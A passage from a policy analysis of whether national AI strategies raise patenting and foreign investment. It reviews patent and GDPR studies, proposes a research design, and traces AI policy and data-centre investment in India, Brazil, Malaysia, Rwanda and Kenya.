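
The governance result for the number of patents is fairly precise and rules out a fall as large as the one estimated for funding. The range for novelty includes an effect as large as the funding estimate, so governance's effect on novelty is better described as unknown than as absent.

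The governance result fits the idea that publishing a strategy is easy and changes little. It might even be stronger evidence than it looks, because each analysis covers only one type of policy. If a strategy led to research grants a year later, the governance estimate should include the effect of those grants. A result near zero therefore suggests that strategies did not reliably lead to the kind of funding that changed inventors' work.

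But the comparison could also hide an effect. Some countries without a governance policy may already have had funding programmes, which would have lowered their patent counts and made the adopters look better by comparison. The category also mixes strategies with public consultations and AI projects inside ministries. A fully funded strategy counts the same as an unfunded one, although Liu and colleagues found a similar overall pattern when they replaced the yes-or-no measure for all policies with the size of the budget.

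Liu and colleagues say that all the policies in their sample, including those with ethical guidelines, were meant to promote AI, so the results for regulation don't mean that governments had restricted it. Most of the guidance and regulation came from European countries, so this estimate may partly reflect other reasons European inventors fell behind.

The study also split policies by the group each one was meant to help. After policies aimed at firms with fewer than ten employees, the number of AI patents rose by about 10 percent. Policies for universities and researchers were associated with greater novelty but about 13 percent fewer patents. The small-firm result covers patents by all inventors in the country and doesn't show that any small firm grew.

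### The same method, country by country

Liu and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of 25 countries. The average pattern of more novelty and fewer patents appears in only ten. Both fell in nine countries, patents rose while novelty fell in five, and both rose in China. The correlation between the effects on novelty and on patents is −0.41, which they see as support for a trade-off between novelty and output. Without Argentina and Brazil, it would be about −0.24, and neither country's novelty estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

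Six of the 25 are emerging economies. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Country | First policy, according to the study | Year | Novel share, percentage points | AI patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | National AI plan | 2018 | +18.1 | −13%* |
| Brazil | Digital transformation strategy | 2018 | −6.0 | +25%* |
| China | "Internet+" AI action plan | 2016 | +0.4 | +13%* |
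| India | Centre of excellence for connected devices and AI | 2015 | −6.1* | +2% |
| Mexico | National AI agenda | 2018 | −3.1 | −17%* |
| Türkiye | Cloud computing and big data laboratory | 2013 | +2.3 | −1% |

Some of the estimates are positive and others negative, and some are hard to believe as effects of policy. Mexico's short-lived plan is unlikely to have caused a 17 percent fall in patenting by the end of 2019, and a digital strategy is equally unlikely to have caused a 25 percent rise in Brazil over the same two years. Because the method examines one country at a time, it cannot separate the effect of the policy from the effects of anything else that changed there in those years.

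Few of the "first policies" in the table are national AI strategies. Japan's is a supercomputing project, Britain's is the Alan Turing Institute, and Norway's is a law on testing self-driving vehicles. Canada's is a 2016 directive on automated decisions in government, not the national strategy it adopted a year later. The main result is therefore about the start of government interest in AI, broadly defined.

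The number of policies in the sample is also uncertain. The newer draft gives 120 policies for 2011 to 2019 in one place and 188 for 2006 to 2019 in another, while its table of policies by country adds up to more than 250. The earlier draft gives 188, but dates them to 2011–2022 on one page and 2011–2019 on the next. Perhaps there were 120 policies up to 2019 and 188 up to 2022. The uncertainty matters more for the split by type than for the main result, which uses only the date of each country's first policy. The drafts also describe different ways of finding AI patents outside the United States but report the same total. These inconsistencies suggest that the paper was unfinished, and the published version may have different numbers.

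### Data protection law and AI patents

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a strict law on how organisations may use personal data, offers another way to test whether rules slow AI innovation. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) compared EU members with other countries, 48 in all, from 2000 to 2019. It left out six countries, including Japan, Argentina and South Korea, whose privacy laws were about as strict as the GDPR.

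Yoon and colleagues date the policy from 2011, when the EU revived its plan to reform data protection, because they argue that inventors adjust as soon as they expect a rule. The EU adopted the law in 2016 and began to enforce it in 2018. After 2011, EU countries produced 10.8 percent fewer AI patents a year than expected from their earlier gap with the comparison countries. The two groups had followed similar trends until then.

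All the EU countries entered the treated group at the same time, so anything else that affected Europe from 2011 onwards, such as the eurozone debt crisis, could look like an effect of the law. Yoon and colleagues control for economic growth and research spending, which helps but may not capture everything a crisis does to young technology companies. They also report that the result holds if the treatment period starts in 2016 or 2018. This offers limited reassurance, because a gap that widened steadily for any reason would appear with all three start dates.

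The estimated effects were larger in some cultures than in others, but a few of these figures can't be right as stated. For EU countries with low scores for "indulgence" (roughly, how freely a society lets people enjoy themselves), the reported drop in patents is about 103 percent. The regression coefficient was read directly as a percentage, and the correct conversion gives a drop of 64 percent. The same correction changes the main result only slightly, from 10.8 percent to 10.2 percent.

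According to Yoon and colleagues, some earlier researchers found that firms responded to the regulation by investing more in research and filing more patents. Others found that technology firms received less venture capital, or that innovation shifted from radical to incremental.

The estimate is close to the 8 percent fall that Liu and colleagues found after guidance and regulation, but the two results aren't independent, because both rely on the US patent office's dataset to identify AI patents and come largely from Europe in the 2010s. If European companies fell behind in AI for some other reason, both studies would probably attribute part of the gap to rules.

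Even if the estimate is right, its practical importance for an emerging economy is limited. South African inventors filed 940 AI patents from 2006 to 2019, or about 67 a year, so a 10 percent fall would mean about seven fewer a year. A government would have to weigh that loss against the protection the law gives its citizens and the legal certainty it gives foreign companies that want to handle those citizens' data.

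### How far the patent results reach

Only nine of the 42 countries in the patent data are emerging economies, and none is low-income. India, Brazil, Mexico, Türkiye, South Africa and Argentina together have about 3 percent of the inventors in countries with a policy. Egypt appears in the policy data with an average budget of $30 million a year, but the paper lists no Egyptian AI inventors, so its policies can't have influenced the results.

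The budgets also differed greatly. According to Liu and colleagues, India spent an average of $55 million a year on its AI policies and South Africa $10 million, compared with nearly $1.7 billion in the United States. If policies change inventors' work through the money spent, an American estimate is weak evidence of what a strategy with a small budget would do.

Most emerging economies adopted their strategies too late to be included in a study whose data end in 2019. Data from later years would let researchers include some of these countries, but not those whose inventors file very few patents.

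Patents miss much of what poorer countries want from AI. A Nigerian start-up that adapts a foreign model to Hausa may create jobs and useful software without inventing anything patentable. The study's design also leaves out new inventors, because it estimates how each person's patenting changed, and someone who files a first patent after the policy has no earlier record for comparison. A training programme could therefore double the number of AI inventors without changing the main result.

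Liu and colleagues counted inventors in a separate country-level analysis and found about 25 percent fewer after adoption than in comparison countries. But the decline began before the policies were adopted, so they reasonably do not call it an effect of the policies.

Research on industrial policy in general also gives little reason to expect a quick rise in patenting. Baquié, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping Innovation* that such policies did not, on average, increase domestic patent applications within four years. The exceptions were policies for sectors with a clearer case for support, such as infant industries. Foreign inventors temporarily filed more patents, apparently to protect their technology in the promoted sector. A foreign company can file patents without building anything or hiring anyone in the country, so a rise in foreign patents is not a substitute for data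 on foreign investment.

### Studies of regions within China

No published study appears to estimate the effect of a national AI strategy on foreign direct investment, start-ups or research in developing countries. The closest work compares places within China, where the central government chose certain cities as AI pilot zones. The statistics are easier because there are far more cities to compare than there are emerging economies. *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience* (Peng and Cai, 2026) compared 283 cities from 2010 to 2023 and found that the pilot zones raised an index of urban resilience by 0.038.

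Other researchers have used similar designs to study outcomes closer to investment. *Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship* (Wang) uses household surveys from 2014 to 2022 to study whether young adults in pilot cities start businesses. *Impact of national new generation artificial intelligence innovation and development pilot zones* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether firms in future industries enter the zones. The same approach could show whether pilot zones attract foreign companies.

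A comparison of Chinese cities with and without pilot zones could not show what a national strategy does, because the same strategy covers every city. A pilot zone might also gain companies by drawing them from a neighbouring city, with no benefit to the country. And governments rarely choose pilot cities at random, so the pilot group may include a disproportionate number of cities that were already about to grow.

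AI policy also varies between provinces within China. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) counts 3,231 AI-related policies that Chinese provinces issued between 2011 and 2020. The study uses the number in force in a start-up's province to isolate the part of its AI investment that came from incentives such as cash subsidies and tax breaks. This works only if the policies affect start-ups through AI alone, and a province that subsidises AI may well help start-ups in other ways too.

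*Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that 71 percent of Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture funding received the government's money first. Government funding may have acted as a signal to private investors, but it would also have come first if government funds preferred younger firms.

### What a study of foreign investment would need

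A researcher could begin by listing the dates on which emerging economies adopted their strategies. Trackers disagree on these dates, so the list should record cabinet approval and publication separately, and the researcher should check whether the results change with which date is used.

A before-and-after comparison should also record what each strategy contains, so that researchers can test whether investment rises more after strategies with a budget or a measure for investors than after strategies with neither.

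The best outcome to measure would probably be the number of new foreign projects in each country, sector and year. Total foreign investment is too erratic. It fell by 11 percent worldwide in 2024 before recovering, according to UNCTAD, and one deal can dominate a country's figures, as happened in Egypt. Counting projects gives less weight to a single very large announcement, though researchers would later need to check how many of the announced projects were built. For start-ups, a second outcome could come from the commercial database used in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

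The analysis could borrow from Harding and Javorcik's study of investment promotion, which compared targeted with untargeted sectors:

log(expected projects) = country-year + sector-year + country-sector + *β* × (AI-related sector × strategy in force).

The country-year term controls for anything that affects all sectors in a country that year, such as an election or a new power plant. The sector-year term controls for the worldwide AI boom, and the country-sector term for lasting strengths, such as India's in software. *β* then measures the extra change in AI-related sectors after a country adopts a strategy. The model can also include years with no projects.

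If the number of projects starts to rise a year before the strategy appears, the strategy is probably following the investment. The researcher would also have to check whether the country's total rose, in case the new projects replaced others.

The number of countries would limit the precision of the estimate. In a hypothetical example, 30 adopters each attract two AI-related projects a year, 60 other countries each attract one, and the study covers three years before adoption and three years after. Each group then has 180 projects in each period. If projects arrive independently, the standard error of *β* in a simple comparison of the two groups is the square root of 4/180, or about 0.15. The study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of about 50 percent, but would often miss a smaller one. Real projects tend to come in clusters, which would make the estimate less precise.

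Countries that adopted a strategy by the end of 2022 already have three full years of data after adoption. Countries that adopted one in 2024 won't have that much until the end of December 2027, and even then ministers' choice of when to adopt could bias the result.

If more governments want help with a strategy than donors can assist at once, donors could reduce that bias by drawing lots for the order. For example, if 30 governments applied and an agency could help ten a year, a researcher could compare the first ten with those still waiting. The sample would be too small to detect a modest effect on foreign investment, but the comparison could show whether help with drafting leads governments to set aside money and appoint staff.

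## Country histories: India, Brazil and Malaysia

Too few emerging economies have adopted a strategy for statistical comparisons to show much, but a chronological history of one country can still test whether its strategy brought investment. The investment has to come long enough after the strategy to allow for negotiations, which often take a year or more for a large project. If it came too soon, the strategy almost certainly didn't cause it. Investors or officials should also have mentioned the strategy when they explained the decision, although companies tend to praise a host government's plans whatever their real reasons. Finally, no other cause, such as a tax break or a neighbour's restrictions, should better fit the timing, place and size of the investment. A strategy that passes all three tests is still only a plausible cause.

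### India's strategy and the wait for money

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published the national AI strategy in June 2018. The strategy listed five priority sectors (health, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport) and proposed research centres and shared computing power, but it had no budget of its own.

For several years ministries paid for AI mostly out of general research and technology budgets. In 2023 the finance minister announced three AI centres of excellence, for agriculture, health and sustainable cities, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. All three were on the 2018 strategy's list, so the strategy may have guided what officials chose to fund, but the evidence is weak because almost all governments choose health and many choose agriculture.

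The first large programme came nearly six years after the strategy. On 7 March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years for computing power, Indian models, datasets, applications, skills, start-ups and safety. Computing power accounts for more than 40 percent of the budget, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, a Bangalore think tank.

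Funding is usually a more believable signal than a strategy, but only if the government spends the money. The ministry in charge gave these figures to a committee of India's Parliament, and they are converted here to billions of rupees. India's financial year starts in April.

| Financial year | Ministry's request | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
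| 2025–26 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 2.6 (to 31 December 2025) |
| 2026–27 | 20.0 | 10.0 | – | – |

By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through its five years, the mission had spent 2.7 percent of its money. The government later spent 650 million rupees hosting an AI summit in New Delhi, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*, more than three times what the mission spent in its first financial year. The finance ministry cut the technology ministry's 2025–26 budget because of low spending in the first half of the year. The committee asked the technology ministry to explain why the mission had spent so little.

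Other published figures for the mission's spending look higher. Takshashila Institution writes that the government had disbursed more than 11 billion rupees in computing subsidies alone, about four times the mission's total spending to the end of 2025. That figure is probably the value of support the government had approved. *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026), a budget review by PRS Legislative Research, shows 8 billion rupees for 2025–26, but it uses the revised budget in place of actual spending. According to a ministry reply to the upper house of parliament, cited by the blog veda.ng, the mission's operating body had received 4 billion rupees by 9 February 2026. This is compatible with the committee's figures if the ministry released another 1.2 billion rupees in the intervening weeks.

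### What the Indian mission has produced

The mission has delivered far more computing power than its spending suggests, because private cloud companies buy most of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI models. The companies rent the GPUs to approved users, and the mission pays part of each user's bill.

The first year's spending was low partly because this scheme took time to set up. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a reply to parliament, shows that the government invited cloud companies to apply in August 2024 and closed the bidding in late November. By June 2025 the companies had installed about 17,300 GPUs, half of the 34,333 approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. More than 38,000 GPUs were available by December 2025, against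 an original target of 10,000, and the government announced 20,000 more in February 2026.

Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, but the mission had assigned only 38 percent of them to users, and users were running only 22 percent of the total, according to an official letter reported by the Economic Times and quoted by veda.ng. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that the 14 winning bidders would probably look for customers abroad. That would put idle chips to use but do little for the Indian start-ups the mission is supposed to help.

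A rough calculation shows why spending stays low when use is low. According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects by August 2026. The start-up Sarvam reportedly received 4,096 advanced GPUs for six months, costing 2.47 billion rupees in total, of which the mission was to cover 40 percent. That is a subsidy of about 55 rupees per GPU hour. At that rate, the 9.3 million hours would cost the government only about 500 million rupees, or half a percent of the mission's budget. Sarvam's allocation alone comes to about 18 million hours, so the official total probably leaves out the companies that build large models.

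In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the government should spend more on Indian-language data, because competition between chip companies will make computing cheaper anyway. The low use of the GPUs supports this argument. But a start-up that has to train a model this year can't wait for prices to fall, and the subsidy costs little while few people claim it.

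The mission has met its target of supporting 15 to 20 models, including some with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output). PIB, the government's press office, reports that more than 500 teams applied and that the mission had chosen 12 start-ups by February 2026. By July it was backing 20 proposals, including a 105-billion-parameter model from Sarvam and a speech model from Gnani.ai, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). These models are small by current standards; CNAS puts Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, at 2.8 trillion parameters. They could still be useful in languages that foreign companies neglect.

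Sarvam is the best evidence that the mission drew in private money. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support* links the subsidised computing to a $300 million funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. The government could receive a 1 to 2 percent stake in return for its support. Cheap computing probably made Sarvam more attractive to investors, but venture capital firms had already invested $41 million in it in 2023, before the mission existed.

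In November 2026, critics objected that Sarvam, which had received a subsidy, was offering Chinese models on its commercial platform. The government denied that the company had misused the subsidy, and Sarvam said the platform ran on GPUs bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

Indian AI start-ups raised a record $1.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly double the amount a year earlier (IANS, *India AI funding nearly doubles to record $1.6 billion in Jan-Sep*, 2026). A few large deals drove the increase, while the number of funding rounds fell. A mission that helped start-ups broadly should have led to more rounds, so the pattern looks more like the worldwide rush to invest in a few leading AI companies.

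### Foreign data centres in India

Foreign companies have promised far more than the Indian government has budgeted. The table lists the largest announcements.

| Company | Announced | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | May 2023 | $12.7 billion | To 2030 |
| Microsoft | January 2025 | $3 billion | Two years |
| Google | October 2025 | $15 billion | 2026–2030 |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | $17.5 billion | 2026–2029 |
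| Amazon | December 2025 | $35 billion | To 2030 |

These are plans, and adding them up would count some money twice. Amazon's $35 billion also covers its shopping and delivery businesses. Large Indian companies have also announced more than $100 billion for AI infrastructure and related digital projects, according to a minister's statement to parliament quoted in The Tribune.

Policy could have influenced the investments, since most of the announcements came after the mission and all came after the 2018 strategy. But Amazon's cloud business made its first commitment ten months before the cabinet approved the mission, and seven years is a long time for a strategy without a budget to influence an investor.

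The companies also gave little indication that the strategy influenced their investments. Google linked its data centre hub in Visakhapatnam to Viksit Bharat, the government's general goal of making India a developed country by 2047. Microsoft signed an agreement with the IndiaAI Mission in January 2025, but it mainly covered training and support for developers.

Market size is a better explanation. India has more internet users than any country except China, where American cloud companies face tight restrictions. Some customers also need to keep data in the country. Since 2018, for example, the central bank has required payment companies to store their Indian payment data in India.

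State governments then compete over where the data centres go. Andhra Pradesh, which won Google's project, offered cheaper land and power, and refunds of state taxes. The technology minister of Karnataka, a rival state, put the incentives at 220 billion rupees, about twice the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. The minister had a reason to exaggerate, but even half that amount would exceed the mission's whole budget. Incentives like these probably influenced Google's choice of Visakhapatnam within India more than its choice of India itself.

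The national government made its most generous offer in the budget of February 2026, which promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they provide from data centres in India. Menon notes that they must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. The tax holiday cannot have prompted the investments that companies promised in 2025 unless they expected it, but it could affect how much of that money they spend. The Takshashila Institution expects the budget's tax cuts to increase data-centre demand much more than the mission's subsidies will.

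India's AI policy therefore seems to have had some effect on domestic model builders but little on the largest foreign investments. CNAS counts India among the few places with working government-backed programmes for computing, models and data, and the mission deserves much of the credit. The mission could also help foreign data centres a little by increasing local demand, but only about a fifth of its GPUs are in use, so it is probably adding very little so far.

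### Brazil: from a strategy to a plan with a budget

Brazil's science ministry published the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in April 2021. Pelissari and colleagues, who helped revise it, describe three themes that run throughout (law and ethics, governance, and international cooperation) and six areas of action, from education to public security. Critics said the strategy had no budget, few measurable targets and no clear division of responsibilities. Pelissari and colleagues found that some indicators common in other countries' strategies did not fit the Brazilian strategy's structure well.

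Some public money for AI came before the strategy. The ministry, Brazil's internet steering committee and São Paulo's research foundation had already invited universities and companies to set up applied AI research centres, each with 1 million reais (about $200,000) a year of public money. These centres were therefore not a result of the strategy.

In July 2024 the government presented the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan for 2024 to 2028, worth about 23 billion reais (then about $4 billion). It published the final version in June 2025. The plan gives each group of actions a budget, which corrects the strategy's most obvious weakness.

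| Part of the plan | Billion reais |
|---|---|
| Business innovation | 13.8 |
| Infrastructure and AI development | 5.8 |
| Public services | 1.8 |
| Training and awareness | 1.2 |
| Quick projects to solve specific problems | 0.4 |
| Regulation and governance | 0.1 |

The plan's total of 23 billion reais is less of a commitment than it looks. About 12.7 billion, or 55 percent, was to come as loans, which companies have to repay. Another 5.6 billion was to come as grants from the national science fund, which existed long before the plan. Only about 2.9 billion was to come directly from the federal budget. The government may have redirected some existing money to AI, which is useful but is not new spending.

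There appears to be no clear public total for the plan's money that has reached projects. Loan approvals are a poor substitute, because companies draw the money gradually and may never draw all of it. A company might also have borrowed for the same software under an older credit line. Like India's computing scheme, the plan depends on companies asking for help, so a large budget doesn't guarantee much spending. The government that takes office in January 2027 will control the budgets for the plan's last two years.

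In September 2024, about two months after the government presented the plan, Amazon Web Services promised to invest 10.1 billion reais by 2034 and Microsoft promised 14.7 billion over three years. The plan could not have prompted projects of this size so quickly unless officials had discussed it with the companies beforehand. Both companies were also expanding existing businesses. Amazon had served customers from data centres around São Paulo since 2011, a decade before Brazil had an AI strategy.

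The biggest project is at Pecém, a port in the state of Ceará in the poorer north-east. In December 2025 TikTok announced that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) in a data centre there, with partners that build data centres and wind farms. That is almost nine times the total budget of the government's AI plan, but TikTok has only promised the money, and the first phase was not due to open until 2027.

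Pecém has a tax-favoured export zone, plenty of wind power and undersea cables that land in nearby Fortaleza. These advantages explain why the project is there and not in São Paulo. A national plan can't explain that choice because it applies equally to both places. The zone's rules favour companies that export, so the data centre could do much of its work for users abroad and have little effect on how Brazilian firms use AI.

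Elsewhere in Brazil, high taxes on imported equipment make data centres expensive to build. In September 2025 the government created Redata, a special tax regime that suspended several federal taxes on data centre equipment. In return, companies had to reserve at least 10 percent of their capacity for the domestic market, use clean energy and spend the equivalent of 2 percent of their equipment purchases on research. The government set aside 5.2 billion reais for the regime in 2026 alone, more than the AI plan was to receive directly from the federal budget in total.

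Companies deciding where to build could not rely on the Redata tax break. The president created it by provisional measure, which takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into law within a few months. The measure lapsed in February 2026, after the Chamber of Deputies had passed a replacement bill but before the Senate had voted on it. Brazil's AI bill was also unfinished. News reports had linked TikTok's owner to the Pecém site since April 2025, five months before Redata, so the tax break is unlikely to have prompted that project.

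### Malaysia: the boom in Johor

Malaysia's science ministry wrote a national AI roadmap for 2021 to 2025 and launched it in 2022. It covers governance, research, digital infrastructure, skills, public awareness and cooperation between universities, companies and government. The roadmap had little dedicated funding at first. The 2024 budget gave 20 million ringgit (about $4 million) to a university for the country's first AI faculty.

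In the same years Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore, became one of the world's fastest-growing data-centre markets. It had about 10 megawatts of capacity in 2021. By 2024 companies had built, started or planned more than 1,000 megawatts there. Nvidia and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL announced a 20 billion ringgit AI project in the state in December 2023, and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, planned to expand there in 2024.

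Singapore's policy fits the timing of data-centre investment in Malaysia better than Malaysia's roadmap does. Singapore had the region's main cluster of data centres, but the government stopped approving new ones in 2019 because they used a lot of electricity and land. It lifted the pause in January 2022 but approved only about 80 megawatts in its first selection round. Companies that wanted to serve Singapore's banks and internet firms had to build nearby, because distance slows the connection.

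The roadmap applied to the whole of Malaysia, but much of the data-centre growth took place in Johor, next to the Singapore border, which also suggests that proximity to Singapore mattered. Batam, an Indonesian island a short ferry ride from Singapore, attracted data centres too, though fewer. Johor had more land and a better electricity supply than Batam, as well as road and cable links to Singapore.

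Malaysian policy helped attract investment, mostly through measures outside the AI roadmap. The government offered tax allowances for digital infrastructure. In 2023 the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, introduced a fast track that it said would cut the time to connect a data centre from three years or more to about one. Similar help with permits and connections made investment promotion effective elsewhere.

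Proximity to Singapore is a weaker explanation for investments around Kuala Lumpur, which is more than 300 kilometres away. In May 2024 Microsoft promised to invest $2.2 billion in Malaysia over four years, and Google promised $2 billion, including a data centre near the capital. Both companies wanted to serve Malaysian customers as well as the region. Google mentioned the government's policy of using cloud services when it announced its investment, and the trade minister linked the investment to Malaysia's industrial master plan. Neither statement credited the AI roadmap. The cloud policy is a plausible influence because it makes the government a likely customer.

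The prime minister launched the National AI Office in December 2024, after all these announcements, so the office can't have caused them. The 2025 budget gave it 10 million ringgit, about $2 million, and its tasks included writing an action plan for 2026 to 2030. The 2026 budget included a 2 billion ringgit investment in a government-controlled AI cloud. If Malaysian start-ups and ministries use the cloud, it could do more for domestic AI than many foreign data centres do.

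By late 2024 a state committee in Johor had rejected nearly 30 percent of data-centre applications, largely to protect water and electricity supplies. More publicity for Malaysia's AI plans would not have solved those supply problems. By mid-2025 Tenaga Nasional had signed agreements to supply data centres with more than five gigawatts, but the centres were drawing well under one.

Access to chips is another constraint that Malaysia doesn't control. American officials worried that companies were sending advanced chips through Malaysia to China, and in July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. A data centre without the latest chips can still store files and run websites, but it is much less useful for training AI models.

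Malaysia's state governments have also started their own AI projects. CNAS lists one backed by Sarawak, on the island of Borneo, among the projects added in the first half of 2026. Sarawak is far from Singapore and has large hydroelectric dams, so its experience could help separate the effect of cheap power from the effect of Singapore's restrictions.

### Dates, money and likely causes

The last column gives the likeliest cause of the main investments, which are mostly promises rather than money already spent.

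| Country | First AI strategy | First dedicated money | Main investments | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | June 2018 | Centres announced in 2023; IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 | Google, Microsoft and Amazon | Market size; state land, power and tax terms for the choice of site |
| Brazil | April 2021 | Research centres before the strategy; national plan in July 2024 | TikTok in Ceará; Microsoft and Amazon | Wind power, cables and a tax-favoured zone for TikTok; existing customers for the others |
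| Malaysia | Roadmap for 2021–2025 | AI faculty in the 2024 budget; AI office in the 2025 budget | Johor data centres; Microsoft and Google | Singapore's restrictions, land and power in Johor; regional and local demand around Kuala Lumpur |

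## Country histories: Rwanda, Kenya and South Africa

India and Brazil have huge domestic markets, and Malaysia is next to Singapore. Most African governments can't offer investors similar advantages, so they would have to rely more on an AI strategy to attract investment. Rwanda adopted one early and has since received several grants for AI. Kenya adopted one in 2025, ten months after its president announced the country's largest AI investment. South Africa has no finished strategy, yet it has far more cloud investment than Rwanda or Kenya.

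### Rwanda's policy and its partners

Rwanda's cabinet approved the National AI Policy in April 2023, according to KT Press' *Rwanda's AI ambition takes shape as Cabinet approves new agency* (2026), although the OECD dates the policy to 2022. The official summary, *The National AI Policy* (2023) from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, lists 14 recommendations in six areas: skills, computing infrastructure, data, public services, business and ethics.

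The ministry and the utilities regulator developed the policy with GIZ, the German government's development agency; The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali, part of a network run by the World Economic Forum. More than 120 people took part in eight workshops. The French Treasury describes GIZ as the main partner of Rwanda's AI sector, so its role goes beyond drafting the policy.

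The policy aims to make Rwanda a cloud computing host for the whole continent, but its indicator for this goal is only a blueprint for a large data centre. Officials first had to study whether the idea was feasible, find out what makes companies invest in such centres and set aside land. The finance ministry was to recommend tax breaks for cloud projects before anyone offered them. This order is sensible, but it meant that in 2023 the policy planned to study incentives and did not yet offer companies any.

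Another indicator counts the AI professionals trained in Rwanda who go to work elsewhere, which the policy calls "skills export". Rwanda has few employers for them, and some may work remotely for foreign companies and spend their income at home. But the number would also rise if the country were losing its best engineers.

The policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, according to an October 2023 article on allAfrica. A study by McKinsey and the ministry estimated the economic gain at $589 million, or 6 percent of GDP. But Rwanda's GDP was about $14 billion that year, so the gain would be closer to 4 percent. The estimate covers new jobs and greater efficiency from using AI, some of which would come without the policy, and it is not a forecast of foreign investment.

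### Grants, pilots and companies in Rwanda

In April 2025 Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali. The summit's declaration proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, though the proposed size is little indication of how much money will arrive. The money was to come from governments, companies and philanthropists, and a new African AI Council was to guide the work.

At the summit, the Gates Foundation promised $7.5 million for an AI Scaling Hub in Rwanda, which is meant to spread the use of AI tools in health, agriculture and education, according to the Rwandan ministry's newsletter, *TechHub Chronicles* (2025). *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025), in The New Times, reports that the hub's funding had reached 25 billion Rwandan francs, or about $17 million, by October. That is more than a fifth of the policy's estimated cost.

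The policy may have helped to win this grant, but the foundation had other reasons to give it. It had funded health and farming projects in Africa for many years, and the hub follows those interests. The policy's five flagship sectors are health, agriculture, payments, e-commerce and transport, and the hub leaves out the last three. The Kigali centre that hosts the hub also helped to write the policy, so a donor could have learned about Rwanda's plans from the centre without reading the document.

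AI companies have also signed agreements with Rwanda. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon 1000, which offers $50 million in funding, technology and technical help to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. In February 2026 Anthropic signed a memorandum with the government that covers health, education and other public services. Clinics and schools may benefit, but neither agreement is foreign direct investment, because the companies are supplying tools and training without building a lasting business in the country. The agreements could lead to sales if ministries pay for the tools.

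There is less evidence of commercial investment. In 2023 Rwanda expected the AI company InstaDeep to do research in the country and Oracle to set up cloud infrastructure there. But InstaDeep's owner, the German vaccine maker BioNTech, had begun building a factory in Kigali in 2022, before the cabinet approved the AI policy. The factory is a more obvious reason than the policy for InstaDeep to choose Rwanda.

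Shortly before the Kigali summit, the African technology company Cassava announced that it would put Nvidia's AI chips in its data centres, starting in South Africa. It planned to expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The plan did not include Rwanda, although the country was about to host the continent's main AI event. The five chosen countries had much larger economies than Rwanda, and Cassava already had data centres in all of them.

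Three years after the cabinet approved the policy, UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda’s Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) still found gaps in talent, affordable computing and finance. In June 2026 the cabinet approved a National AI Agency, whose mandate covers investment, innovation, adoption and governance. The policy had planned a smaller Responsible AI Office inside the ministry to coordinate the work.

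Evidence on investment promotion suggests that an agency with staff who answer investors' questions and follow up on permits could achieve more than another document. But Capmad's *Rwanda creates National AI Agency to steer its digital strategy* reports that the cabinet left the agency's staffing and funding to later rules, so investors can't yet tell how much help it will be able to give them.

### Kenya's strategy and roadmap

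Kenya launched its strategy on 27 March 2025. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) aims to make the country Africa's leading hub for developing AI models. Its targets include:

- three data centres capable of running AI within five years
- a national factory for AI chips within five years
- two public-private partnership projects within five years
- online resources, such as free cloud credits, for 500 AI start-ups
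- training for at least 1,000 potential investors.

The chip factory is the least realistic of these. A factory for advanced AI chips costs more than $10 billion, many times what Kenya expects to spend on the entire strategy. A plant that made older chips or packaged imported ones would be cheaper but would do little to reduce Kenya's dependence on foreign AI hardware suppliers.

Kenya's strategy gives investors more attention than most other national AI strategies do. Investment is one of its seven themes, and its indicators include the dollar value of foreign direct investment in special economic zones for AI. The strategy sets no baseline or target for this indicator, so almost any inflow would count as progress.

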